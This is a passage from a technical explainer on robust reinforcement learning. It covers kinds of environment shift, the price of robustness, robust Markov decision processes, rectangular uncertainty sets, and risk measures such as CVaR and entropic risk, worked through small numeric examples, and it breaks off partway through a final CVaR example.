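# Does giving up reward for robustness make learning agents more stable in open-ended environments?

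## What does an agent give up, and what does it get in return?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that makes a series of decisions) learns by trial and error which decisions bring the most reward. Researchers have applied it to games, energy systems, trading, robots and the fine-tuning of language models. An agent usually performs well in the environment where it practised, but it can fail badly when something about that environment changes. Robust reinforcement learning methods try to limit such failures, often in exchange for a lower score in the practice environment.

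### The standard problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it with five parts. For a robot that carries boxes in a warehouse, the state is everything that matters about the present moment, such as the robot's position, load and battery charge. The actions are the moves it can make. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For example, an order to drive forward might work 98 times in 100 and leave the wheels spinning the other two. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, say 1 for delivering a box and 0 otherwise. The last part is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

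A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. The return is the total reward that the policy collects in one episode, which is one run of the task:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each step involves chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and standard training tries to maximize the average return. J(π, E) denotes the average return of policy π in environment E. Chi and colleagues scale every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so J is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Other work sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps.

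Any such MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one single policy that achieves the highest J from every starting state. Such a policy is called optimal, and training only for the highest expected return is meant to approximate it. The policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for one transition rule and one reward function, so it may perform poorly if either changes.

### Where a shift can enter

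The nominal environment is the environment, or model of it, in which the agent trains and its designers first report a score. A reward-maximising policy is trained only to maximise expected return there. A shift is any difference between the nominal environment and the one the agent meets later. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over sixty tasks, sorts shifts by where the interaction goes wrong. The agent may receive a false state or reward, the environment may execute a different action from the one the agent chose, or the environment itself may follow different rules. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for comparing robust methods on common tests, divides shifts more finely, into six types. Driving a car gives an everyday example of each.

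| Where the shift enters | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The same action has a different effect | The road is icy, and braking takes longer |
| Observation | The agent's view no longer matches the state | Fog covers the windscreen |
| Action | The car carries out a different command | Worn steering turns the wheels less than the driver intends |
| Reward or cost | The feedback changes | A faulty fuel gauge makes wasteful driving look thrifty |
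| Timing | Sensing or acting comes late | The brakes respond half a second after the pedal |
| Scene or task | The appearance or the goal changes | The passenger asks for another address |

These categories overlap. Gu and colleagues count a delayed sensor reading as a false observation, while Chen and colleagues list timing separately. Moving a goal can change the transitions and rewards as well as what the agent observes.

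Two shifts of the same kind and size can do different amounts of harm. Chen and colleagues distinguish random noise, a fixed change to a parameter, a disturbance that an adversary picks to hurt the current policy, a disturbance whose severity varies during the episode, and several shifts at once. A random gust of wind will often hit a walking robot when it is well balanced, whereas an adversary can time the gust for when one foot is in the air.

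*OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks, models the setup as an MDP with four added operators, which alter the observation, the action, the reward and the environment. When every operator leaves its input unchanged, the result is the ordinary MDP, so the nominal environment is one member of a larger family. A robust policy is trained to keep its return high across a chosen part of that family, called the uncertainty set, as well as in the nominal environment.

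These frameworks differ in which reward they use to score the agent. The agent of Gu and colleagues learns from the false reward but is scored on the true one. *OmniPiano* scores its agent by adding up the altered reward. This choice matters a great deal if the reward signal was wrong from the start.

### Four meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" covers at least four properties, and a policy can have one of them without the others.

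*Shift stability* is a small loss of return under a shift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses "stability" in roughly this sense when it lists robustness to disturbances under "Policy Stability". *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) gives a more exact version, in which a policy is robust if the probability of good performance stays above a stated bound for all test conditions within a chosen distance of the training conditions. A small loss is meaningful only alongside the level of return, because a policy that always keeps the car parked loses nothing on an icy road but also earns little on a dry one.

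*Episode stability* is a small spread of returns between episodes in the same environment, without any shift. A policy that earns 8 every time is stable in this sense, unlike one that earns either 10 or 0. The 2022 paper derives its bounds under shift for policies trained with a risk-sensitive objective, so there is some link between episode stability and shift stability. They are still different properties, since a policy can drive steadily on dry roads and be useless on ice.

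*Training stability* means that training runs of one method that differ only in their random seed produce policies that perform similarly. Chen and colleagues train with five seeds and test each resulting policy in 20 episodes per condition. The spread among one policy's 20 episodes indicates its episode stability, while the differences between the five seeds' averages indicate the method's training stability. A single error bar over all hundred returns would mix the two.

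An agent has *goal stability* if it keeps pursuing the intended goal in new situations. Suppose the warehouse robot always found the delivery bay behind a red door and learned to drive to red doors. If the doors are repainted, it may drive just as skilfully to the wrong place. Return measures goal stability only when the reward matches what the designer wants. If the reward is wrong, a robot could keep its return high under every shift while doing the wrong thing each time.

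### What makes an environment open-ended

An open-ended environment is one that keeps producing tasks or conditions that nobody listed in advance. Researchers have not settled on a formal definition. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) identifies one core property, which is that over an infinite horizon the process occasionally produces something an observer considers new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also requires learnability. Under its definition, there is always something less predictable still to come, but seeing more of the past makes the future easier to predict. A television showing random static doesn't qualify because it stops being novel once the viewer has learned its statistics, and neither does one that keeps switching to unrelated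 noise, because the viewer can't learn to predict it.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can meet both conditions and still gain nothing that improves its performance. Roughly, they call an environment open-ended if sustained improvement in reward requires a continual supply of useful information. Defining an open-ended environment simply as one with unlisted tasks and conditions is looser than any of these definitions. The looser definition is useful for studying robustness because a surprise can wreck an agent's policy even if the agent learns nothing from it.

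A very large range of task variation is not enough to keep an agent's behaviour novel. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits in the task space and in the size of the agent's network.

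When the range of shifts is known, a designer can list them. Chen and colleagues specify each shift by where it enters, which factor it disturbs, in what manner, how strongly and on what schedule, and their evaluation covers 273 such configurations. A designer can train on such a list or plan for its worst entry. In an open-ended environment, the shift that matters may not be on the list. Widening the uncertainty set by raising its radius (the largest allowed distance from the nominal environment) does not help if the set varies only friction and the agent meets a new kind of obstacle.

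Sigaud and colleagues point out that nobody can supply reward functions in advance for tasks that nobody can anticipate. It may then be unclear what return to protect. Other agents add to the difficulty. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) contrasts computer-generated variation, which is fixed before the interaction begins, with opponents and partners whose behaviour evolves in response to one another. An agent's defence can change how these others behave, and therefore what it has to defend against.

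### Price, gain and the break-even chance

Operations researchers coined the phrase "price of robustness" for the loss that a planner accepts under the expected data so that the plan still works when the data change. For two policies, a nominal environment N and a shifted environment S, the price and the corresponding benefit are:

price of robustness = J(reward-maximising policy, N) − J(robust policy, N)

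robustness gain = J(robust policy, S) − J(reward-maximising policy, S)

A pair of policies has one price and as many gains as there are shifts. Some of the gains may be negative.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) plots close counterparts of both quantities, "Nominal-gap" and "Worst-case-gap", against the radius. The Worst-case-gap compares the policies' worst-case costs, whereas the formula above evaluates both policies under the same shift. The robust controller cut worst-case costs sharply, especially at large radii, and raised nominal costs only a little.

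A robust policy that gives up little reward may also gain little robustness. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an example. The policy that was optimal for the nominal model scored 100 on that model, and at one setting its worst-case score was 92.21 over one uncertainty set and 88.56 over another. The robust policies scored between 97.81 and 100 on the nominal model, losing at most 2.19. But the robust policy that scored 100 was identical to the nominal policy, so it gained nothing under any shift.

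At the other extreme, the gain from robustness can be about as large as the scale of the problem allows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) analyses an agent that faces two possible models and plans for only one. The gap between its worst case and that of the best robust policy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is also the upper limit on J. Up to a constant factor, the reward-maximising policy can therefore do as badly as an arbitrary one.

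Whether a trade is worth making also depends on how often the shift occurs. Suppose that S occurs with probability p and N otherwise, and that the agent cannot tell which it is in. The robust policy's average advantage is

p × gain − (1 − p) × price

which is positive when

p > price / (price + gain)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of S. It is meaningful only when the gain under S is positive, because no probability of S can justify a robust policy that gives up reward and gains nothing under S.

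### Two actions

In a simple example, an agent chooses between a risky action and a safe one once per episode. The risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always gives 8. The risky action's average reward in the nominal environment is 9, so a reward-maximising policy chooses it, but a robust policy may choose the safe action.

If a shift raises the failure chance from 0.1 to 0.4, the risky action's average reward falls from 9 to 6, while the safe action's stays at 8. Choosing the safe action therefore gives up 9 − 8 = 1 if the shift doesn't happen and gains 8 − 6 = 2 if it does. The two actions break even when the chance of a shift is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three, because the risky action then averages ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 6 = 8. If the shift is more likely than that, the safe action has the higher average reward.

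The size of the shift moves the answer a good deal:

| Failure chance after the shift | Value of the risky action | Gain from the safe action | Break-even chance of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.5 | −0.5 | none |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 8 | 1 in 9 |

A mild shift gives no reason for caution however often it comes, while a ruinous one justifies caution at quite low odds.

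The safe action has full episode stability because its reward never varies. The risky action's reward has a standard deviation of 3 in the nominal environment and about 4.9 after the failure chance shifts to 0.4. Even after that shift, the risky action earns more reward than the safe one in six episodes out of ten, so a short test could easily favour the wrong policy. The example doesn't address training stability, which depends on the learning method, and it assumes that the rewards measure what the designer wants.

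The example is also a closed world, since Zhu and Van Roy prove that no choice among a fixed, finite set of actions is open-ended by their definition. With two actions, one bit of information is always enough to identify the better one. But the example does show how little of the calculation is still possible when the list of shifts is incomplete. A designer can measure the reward given up before deployment, in the nominal environment. To measure the gain, the designer needs a particular shift to test, and to estimate p, some idea of how often that shift occurs. An unlisted shift could even lower the payoff of the safe action. If it cut that payoff to 4 and left the risky action worth 6, the gain would be −2, and the cautious agent would have given up reward to protect against the wrong shift.

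### Optimal for which objective?

Robust training sacrifices optimality only when return is measured in the nominal environment. If the chance of failure shifts to 0.4 half the time, the risky action averages 7.5 and the safe action 8, so the safe action is optimal for average return over both environments.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports the same effect in three small models. Under worst-case transitions, a planner that optimised the nominal model ended with long-run average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, where the best possible values were 0, −0.075 and 0.4. In two of the models, more computation did not help, and the planner chose the risky controller at every budget tested. The paper attributes the gaps to the planner's objective, which was to maximise reward under the nominal transitions rather than the worst-case ones.

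Robust objectives also differ from one another. *OmniPiano* averages the return over random disruptions. The classical robust MDP, as Chen and colleagues write it, scores a policy by its lowest expected return over the uncertainty set (maximin). If the same shift has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the risky action scores higher under averaging, at 8.7 against 8. Under maximin, the safe action scores higher however rare the shift is, at 8 against 6.

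## How does an agent plan for the worst case?

The maximin rule comes from statistics. The mathematician Abraham Wald defined it in a 1939 paper, according to *Abraham Wald*, a biography in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considers someone who must act without knowing which of several probability distributions is true. Under each distribution, every decision rule has a risk, roughly its expected loss. Wald's minimax solution is the rule with the lowest maximum risk. This is maximin with losses in place of rewards.

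Wald thought the rule reasonable when nobody knows how probable each distribution is. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the minimax rule gives the best average result for what he called a least favourable choice of probabilities, one that makes the best achievable average as bad as possible. In the earlier example with two actions, suppose a shift raises the risky action's failure chance from 0.1 to 0.4. If the shift has probability p, the best average reward is the larger of 8 and 9 − 3p, which is lowest, at 8, when p is at least one third. The maximin agent therefore makes the same choice as an agent that maximises average reward and believes the shift has at least a one-in-three chance.

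Control engineers came to worst-case planning after they were surprised to find that an optimal controller may have no margin for error. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the average of a quadratic cost for a linear system with random noise, and has to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements. Engineers knew that if the controller could see the whole state, it would stay stable even when the gain (strength) of its commands differed from the nominal value by up to 6 decibels, a factor of about two. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

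His counterexample has two state variables, one measurement and one control input. Let m be the true gain of the input, which the controller assumes to be 1. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on the state in the cost function, and σ is the intensity of the noise driving the system. With q and σ both equal to 1, an input about 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With both at 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. Each controller is optimal for the system it was designed for. Doyle suggested that designers might recover some robustness by making the estimator less than optimal, for example by designing it for noise that does not exist.

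### The robust Markov decision process

A planner that works from an MDP has a similar weakness. It usually estimates the transition probabilities from data and then treats the estimates as the truth. In their review of the field, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) connect this to the "optimizer's curse". The policy that looks best under the estimates tends to be one whose value they overstate, so on average it performs worse than predicted. In a sequential problem, the same error also distorts every later decision.

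Researchers had studied MDPs with imprecise probabilities since the 1970s, but the modern form comes from two papers that appeared in journals in 2005. One is by Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, to give the title and date of its first version. The other is by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. A robust MDP replaces the single transition rule P with an uncertainty set U of possible rules, and the planner solves

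max over policies π of [ min over models P in U of J(π, P) ]

The inner minimum works like an opponent, often called nature in the literature, that chooses the most damaging model in U after seeing the policy. If U contains only the nominal model, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary MDP is solvable because its return breaks up over time. Let V(s) be the highest expected return the agent can get from state s onwards. The Bellman equation says that V(s) equals the reward of the best action now plus γ times the average value of the state that follows. Iyengar proved a robust counterpart:

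V(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] }

U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions when the agent takes action a in state s. The minimum over this set is the only change from the standard Bellman equation.

To solve the equation, a planner starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 5 in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed p, the two sums differ by at most 5γ, since p only averages the next-state values. Taking the minimum over p cannot widen this gap, because if each number in a list changes by at most 5γ, their minimum changes by at most 5γ. The same holds for the maximum over actions. Each round therefore multiplies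 the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary case, and the guesses converge to a single solution.

### Robust value iteration, step by step

In each sweep of robust value iteration, the planner goes through every state. For each action, it uses the values from the previous sweep to find the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the lowest sum. It then records the highest of these sums as the state's new value. The planner stops when a sweep changes no value by more than a small tolerance.

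Suppose the warehouse robot can drive fast or slowly. Fast driving earns 10 per step but has a 0.1 chance of causing a breakdown, and slow driving earns 8 and never causes one. After a breakdown, the robot earns nothing for one step while it is repaired, then goes back to work. The discount factor is 0.9, and the uncertainty set allows any breakdown chance from 0 to 0.3 for fast driving. A broken robot is always worth less than a working one, so the worst case is always a breakdown chance of 0.3.

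| Sweep | Fast, worst case | Slow | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 21.0 |
| Limit | 79.8 | 80 | 80 | 72 |

In sweep 2, fast driving is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 16.3, while slow driving is worth 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. Slow driving also has the higher value in every later sweep, so the robust policy is to drive slowly.

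The reward-maximising policy always drives fast. It earns 91.7 if the breakdown chance is 0.1 and 78.7 if it is 0.3, whereas the robust policy earns 80 either way. The robust policy therefore loses 11.7 in the first case and gains 1.3 in the second, so it has the higher expected return only if the probability that the breakdown chance is 0.3 exceeds about 0.9. Maximin selects the policy with the best worst case without weighing this loss against the gain, so it gives up any amount of nominal return for even the smallest improvement in the worst case.

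### How far may nature go?

Most uncertainty sets contain every distribution p within some distance of the nominal distribution q. Three distances are common:

total variation = ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|

chi-squared = Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))² / q(s′)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / q(s′) )

Total variation is the simplest distance to interpret because it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case within a radius ρ, probability ρ moves from the best outcomes to the worst one.

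In the two-action example, if nature may only use outcomes that can already occur, it moves probability from the risky action's reward of 10 to its reward of 0. The risky action's worst-case value at radius ρ is then 9 − 10ρ, which is 8 at a radius of 0.1 and 7 at 0.2. The safe action has only one outcome, so its value is 8 at every radius. The planner switches from the risky action to the safe one at a radius of 0.1.

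The other two distances lead to the same worst cases at different radii:

| Worst failure chance | Value of the risky action | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.154 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.311 |

A radius can therefore be interpreted only once the designer has specified the distance. With the chi-squared distance, the worst case for the risky action is 9 − 3√ρ, which is the mean minus √ρ standard deviations. Risk-averse objectives often subtract a similar penalty for spread, and many of them are worst cases over particular uncertainty sets.

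The distances also differ in which outcomes they allow. Chi-squared and KL distances become infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out, so no finite radius admits a new kind of event. Total variation does admit one, unless the designer forbids it as above. Without that restriction, nature could also shift some of the safe action's probability from a reward of 8 to a reward of 0, which would leave the action worth 8 − 8ρ. The planner would then switch to the safe action at a radius of 0.5 instead of 0.1, because allowing unlisted disasters for every action weakens the case for the safe one.

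Finding the minimum over p adds computation to every sweep, though often not much. Iyengar found that, for several families of sets built from data, the extra factor typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) uses KL bounds and reports the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

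For some sets, the agent doesn't need to search for the worst case. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that replaces the search with a penalty. For a set based on total variation, the penalty is γρ times the difference between the highest and lowest state values. In the one-step example, with no discounting, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which again reduces the risky action's value from 9 to 8.

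The formula is fast because it ignores the rule that probabilities cannot be negative. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the set may then include absurd models and make the policy needlessly cautious. But if the radius is the same for every state and action, the penalty lowers all the values equally and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The safe action would lose 1 along with the risky one. The penalty changes behaviour only if the designer varies the radius across states or actions, for instance by making it larger where data are scarce.

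### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature's choice of next-state distribution for one state and action doesn't limit its choice for any other. The name comes from the case of two unknown probabilities, where such a set is a rectangle in the plane.

Iyengar's proof shows why the assumption makes the problem tractable. The return from a state is the immediate reward plus the return from the next state. If nature's choice now doesn't limit its later options, it can first find the worst future from each possible next state and then the worst transition to those states. The planner can therefore work backwards one step at a time. If a choice now did limit nature's later options, nature might cause a smaller loss now in order to cause a larger one later, and V(s) would no longer contain enough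 information.

A rectangular set is convenient, but its worst case may combine bad outcomes that cannot happen together. Suppose the robot's route crosses two bridges. Each crossing earns 10, or 6 if the wind hits the robot. The first bridge is exposed only to an east wind and the second only to a west wind, and the wind doesn't change during a trip. The true worst case is therefore 10 + 6 = 16. A rectangular set allows an east wind at the first bridge and a west wind at the second, so its worst case is 6 + 6 = 12. If a sheltered route earns 14, a planner using the rectangular set chooses it, even though it earns 2 less than the bridge route does in the true worst case.

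Estimation errors cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a designer estimates one probability in each of 20 states, with independent errors, and gives each a 95% interval. The chance that all 20 true values lie at or beyond the bad ends of their intervals is about 1 in 10³², but a rectangular planner prepares for exactly that case. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets are ellipsoids, which exclude such extreme combinations. A planner that runs value iteration on an ellipsoid in effect solves the problem for a larger rectangular set around it, and the resulting policy may do poorly on new data.

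Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is hard. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities. If a robot gets through one door with unknown probability x and through the next with probability 1 − x, it gets through both with probability x(1 − x), which is lowest at one end of x's range. Thirty such unknowns have about a billion combinations of endpoints. When the unknowns interact, no known method always avoids a search on that scale.

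Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for one of them would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have none so far. Ou and Bi argue for hardness by turning a logical formula into a robust MDP. Each clause of the formula becomes a state, and the truth values of its variables decide where the agent goes next. Because a variable must have the same value in every clause, solving the MDP would also settle whether any assignment makes the whole formula true, a standard NP-hard problem. Under rectangularity, each clause could have its own values, and the problem would split into separate, easy ones. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that scoring a fixed policy is hard even when the uncertainty set is a convex solid with flat sides.

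### Less cautious sets

A milder assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately in each state, but nature must fix the outcomes of all the actions in a state together, before seeing which one the agent takes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément, uses a small MDP to show that this difference matters when the agent can randomise. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, each leads to a bad state. Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1. If nature could choose p separately for each action, it would make both lead to the bad state. If nature must choose a single p for the state, an agent that tosses a fair coin to pick its action reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is.

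This does not help with the bridges, because the wind links two different states. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a mixture of r underlying factors with fixed weights, and nature chooses each factor once for all states. For example, a slippery floor might be one factor that affects many manoeuvres to different degrees.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this link helps less than researchers had hoped. When rewards do not depend on the next state, scoring a policy over an r-rectangular set gives the same answer as scoring it over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is because the version of a factor that leads to the worst next states is the worst one everywhere, so the worst case never requires a trade-off between harm in one state and harm in another.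 The bridges do involve such a trade-off, because an east wind is harmful at one and harmless at the other. Grand-Clément and colleagues also showed that (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are the only ones that work with Bellman-type equations for every possible reward function.

Another approach limits how often things can go wrong. In "lightning does not strike twice" models, the transition probabilities may differ from their nominal values in only a limited number of states. The k-rectangular sets generalise this idea. After any history, the transition probabilities that are still possible form one of at most k sets, and the planner adds the current set to the state. If the robot knows that the wind can hit it only once, it plans with its position and the number of gusts left, and it correctly values the bridges at 16. The policy now needs a memory of past gusts. Grand-Clément and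 colleagues also note that researchers had studied k-rectangular sets only for problems with a fixed number of steps.

Li and colleagues adjust the policy and nature's model by following gradients instead of using the Bellman equation. They make small changes in the direction that helps each side most. Their first method for finding the worst model adds random noise to the steps so the search can escape a model that is only locally the worst. It reaches the true worst case but is slow. Their second method is faster but approximate, and its error grows as the set gets further from rectangular. Improving the policy to within ε of the best worst case takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

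### Choosing the radius

A planner can choose the radius from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a record of past transitions to build a confidence region, a set that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen probability 1 − β. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. If the region contains the true probabilities, the policy's real expected return is at least the worst case the planner computed.

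Suppose a designer has seen the risky action fail in 2 of 20 trials. The estimated failure chance is 0.1, with a 95% margin of roughly 0.13. The worst-case value is about 7.7, so the planner chooses the safe action. After 10 failures in 100 trials, the estimate is still 0.1, but the margin is only about 0.06. The worst-case value rises to 8.4, so the planner chooses the risky action. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so this planner becomes less cautious as it collects data.

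A larger model needs wider intervals. To be 95% sure that 1,000 intervals all contain their true values at once, a designer using the simplest correction sets each one at 99.995% confidence, which makes it roughly twice as wide as a 95% interval. This is another reason rectangular sets built from data tend to be cautious.

A confidence region only covers errors in measuring the nominal environment. A million trials on a dry floor would shrink the radius almost to zero and give no information about a wet floor. A radius that protects against shifts has to be based on something else, usually engineering knowledge. An engineer who knows that loads vary between 0 and 20 kilograms can simulate both extremes and make the set large enough to include the results. *Robust Multistage Decision Making* (Delage and Iancu, 2015) describes early work on robust optimisation in which the size of the set expresses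 the decision-maker's aversion to ambiguity. On that view, data alone cannot determine the radius because it is partly a preference.

If the radius is too small, the agent can earn less than the worst case it planned for. At a total-variation radius of 0.05, the risky action has a worst-case value of 8.5 and the planner chooses it. If the failure chance then shifts to 0.4, the action earns 6 on average, the same as if the planner had made no allowance for error. If the radius is above 0.1 and no shift occurs, the agent gives up an average of 1 per episode without any benefit. A very large radius can also stop the planner from telling good actions from bad ones. If probability can move to any outcome, both actions have a worst-case value of 0 at a radius of 1, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

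## Do risk-averse and regularised objectives give the same protection?

A designer who cannot specify an uncertainty set can change the training objective instead. A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to a policy's worst episodes in the nominal environment. A regularised objective adds a term unrelated to the task, such as a bonus for varied behaviour. Neither involves a changed environment, but many of these objectives equal a policy's worst-case performance over some uncertainty set. These sets differ a good deal, so the objectives give quite different protection.

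### CVaR

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

In the two-action example, the risky action gives a reward of 0 in 10 episodes out of 100 and 10 in the other 90. The worst half of these episodes has 10 zeros and 40 tens, which average 8, and the worst fifth has 10 zeros and 10 tens, which average 5. The safe action is worth 8 at every α, so the agent switches to it when α falls below one half.

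CVaR also has a second form, called its dual. Let Z be the return, p the nominal distribution of outcomes and q an altered one:

CVaR(Z) = min over q of E_q[Z], where q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every outcome ω

Nature minimises the average by raising the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then that of the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. Each of these outcomes now has 1/α times its nominal probability, so their nominal probabilities add up to α. They are therefore the worst fraction α, and their average is the CVaR.

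At α = ½, the worst case doubles the failure chance from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives the risky action a value of 8. A total-variation radius of 0.1 gives the same result. At α = ⅕, the worst-case failure chance is 0.5 and the value is 5. Protecting against a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 requires an α of ¼ or less.

CVaR caps the factor by which each probability can be multiplied, so its protection depends on the nominal probability. If the nominal failure probability is 0.01, CVaR at α = ½ protects against a probability of up to 0.02, while a total-variation radius of 0.1 protects against up to 0.11. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that the reweighting only affects events with nonzero probability. In a deterministic simulator, no reweighting is possible, so the best policy by CVaR is the reward-maximising one.

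### Entropic risk

Entropic risk replaces the sharp cut-off with an exponential:

entropic risk = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)]

A low return Z makes exp(−βZ) large, so bad outcomes dominate the average, and more so as the coefficient β rises. The risky action is worth about 8.4 when β is 0.1 and 7.5 when β is 0.2. The safe action is still worth 8, so the agent switches to it when β reaches about 0.15.

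In the dual form, nature may choose any reweighting of the possible outcomes but pays for its KL distance from the nominal distribution:

entropic risk = min over q of { E_q[Z] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) }

To derive this, let q* be the distribution proportional to p(ω)exp(−βZ(ω)). Writing out KL(q‖q*) and rearranging gives, for every q,

E_q[Z] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) = entropic risk + (1/β) KL(q‖q*)

The last term is never negative and equals zero only when q = q*, so the minimum is the entropic risk. At a coefficient of 0.1, q* raises the probability of failure to 0.23, which lowers the average reward to 7.68. The KL penalty adds 0.73, for a total of 8.41.

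The same identity shows that the average return under any shifted distribution q is at least the entropic risk minus KL(q‖p)/β. If the failure chance shifts to 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.311. With β = 0.2, the bound is 7.53 − 0.311/0.2 = 5.97, just below the risky action's true average of 6 after the shift.

Entropic value at risk, a related measure, puts a hard limit on KL distance instead of penalising it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives its dual as the worst average over all q within a KL distance of −log α from the nominal model. Under this measure, the risky action is worth 8 when α is about 0.96. Because both entropic measures rely on KL distance, they ignore outcomes that the nominal model rules out, as CVaR does.

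### One budget for the whole episode

In a task with many steps, Z is the return of a whole episode. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that CVaR then protects against worst-case changes to the transition probabilities, which may be multiplied at every step as long as the product of the multipliers along any path does not exceed 1/α. Making a disaster early in the episode more likely therefore leaves less room to raise probabilities later on that path.

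The warehouse robot's two bridges show how CVaR differs from a rectangular set. Suppose each bridge now has an independent 0.1 chance of wind. A calm trip earns 20, a trip with one gust 16 and a trip with two gusts 12. The worst tenth of trips includes all those with two gusts, which have probability 0.01, and enough with one gust to make up the other 0.09. These trips average 15.6. A rectangular adversary that could multiply each gust's probability by ten would make both gusts certain, for a return of 12. If the sheltered route earns 14, a CVaR planner crosses the bridges, while a rectangular planner takes the sheltered route.

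This advantage disappears if the planner applies CVaR at every step instead of once to the total. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with proving that such step-by-step risk measures are equivalent to robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets.

### Where planning with CVaR goes wrong

A shared budget makes planning harder because the best action can depend on how much has already gone wrong. One solution uses another formula for CVaR:

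CVaR(Z) = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[max(w − Z, 0)] }

The planner tracks the reward so far to work out how far the episode may fall short of the target w. But this running total can take a huge range of values, so Chow and colleagues proposed instead tracking the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. They claimed that their method approximates the optimal policy for every risk level at once, and many later algorithms built on it.

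Hau and colleagues proved that the method can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels. An extension of the two-action example shows how this can happen. With probability one half, the agent receives 9 and has no choice to make. Otherwise, it chooses between the risky action and the safe one. The designer wants the best CVaR at α = ½.

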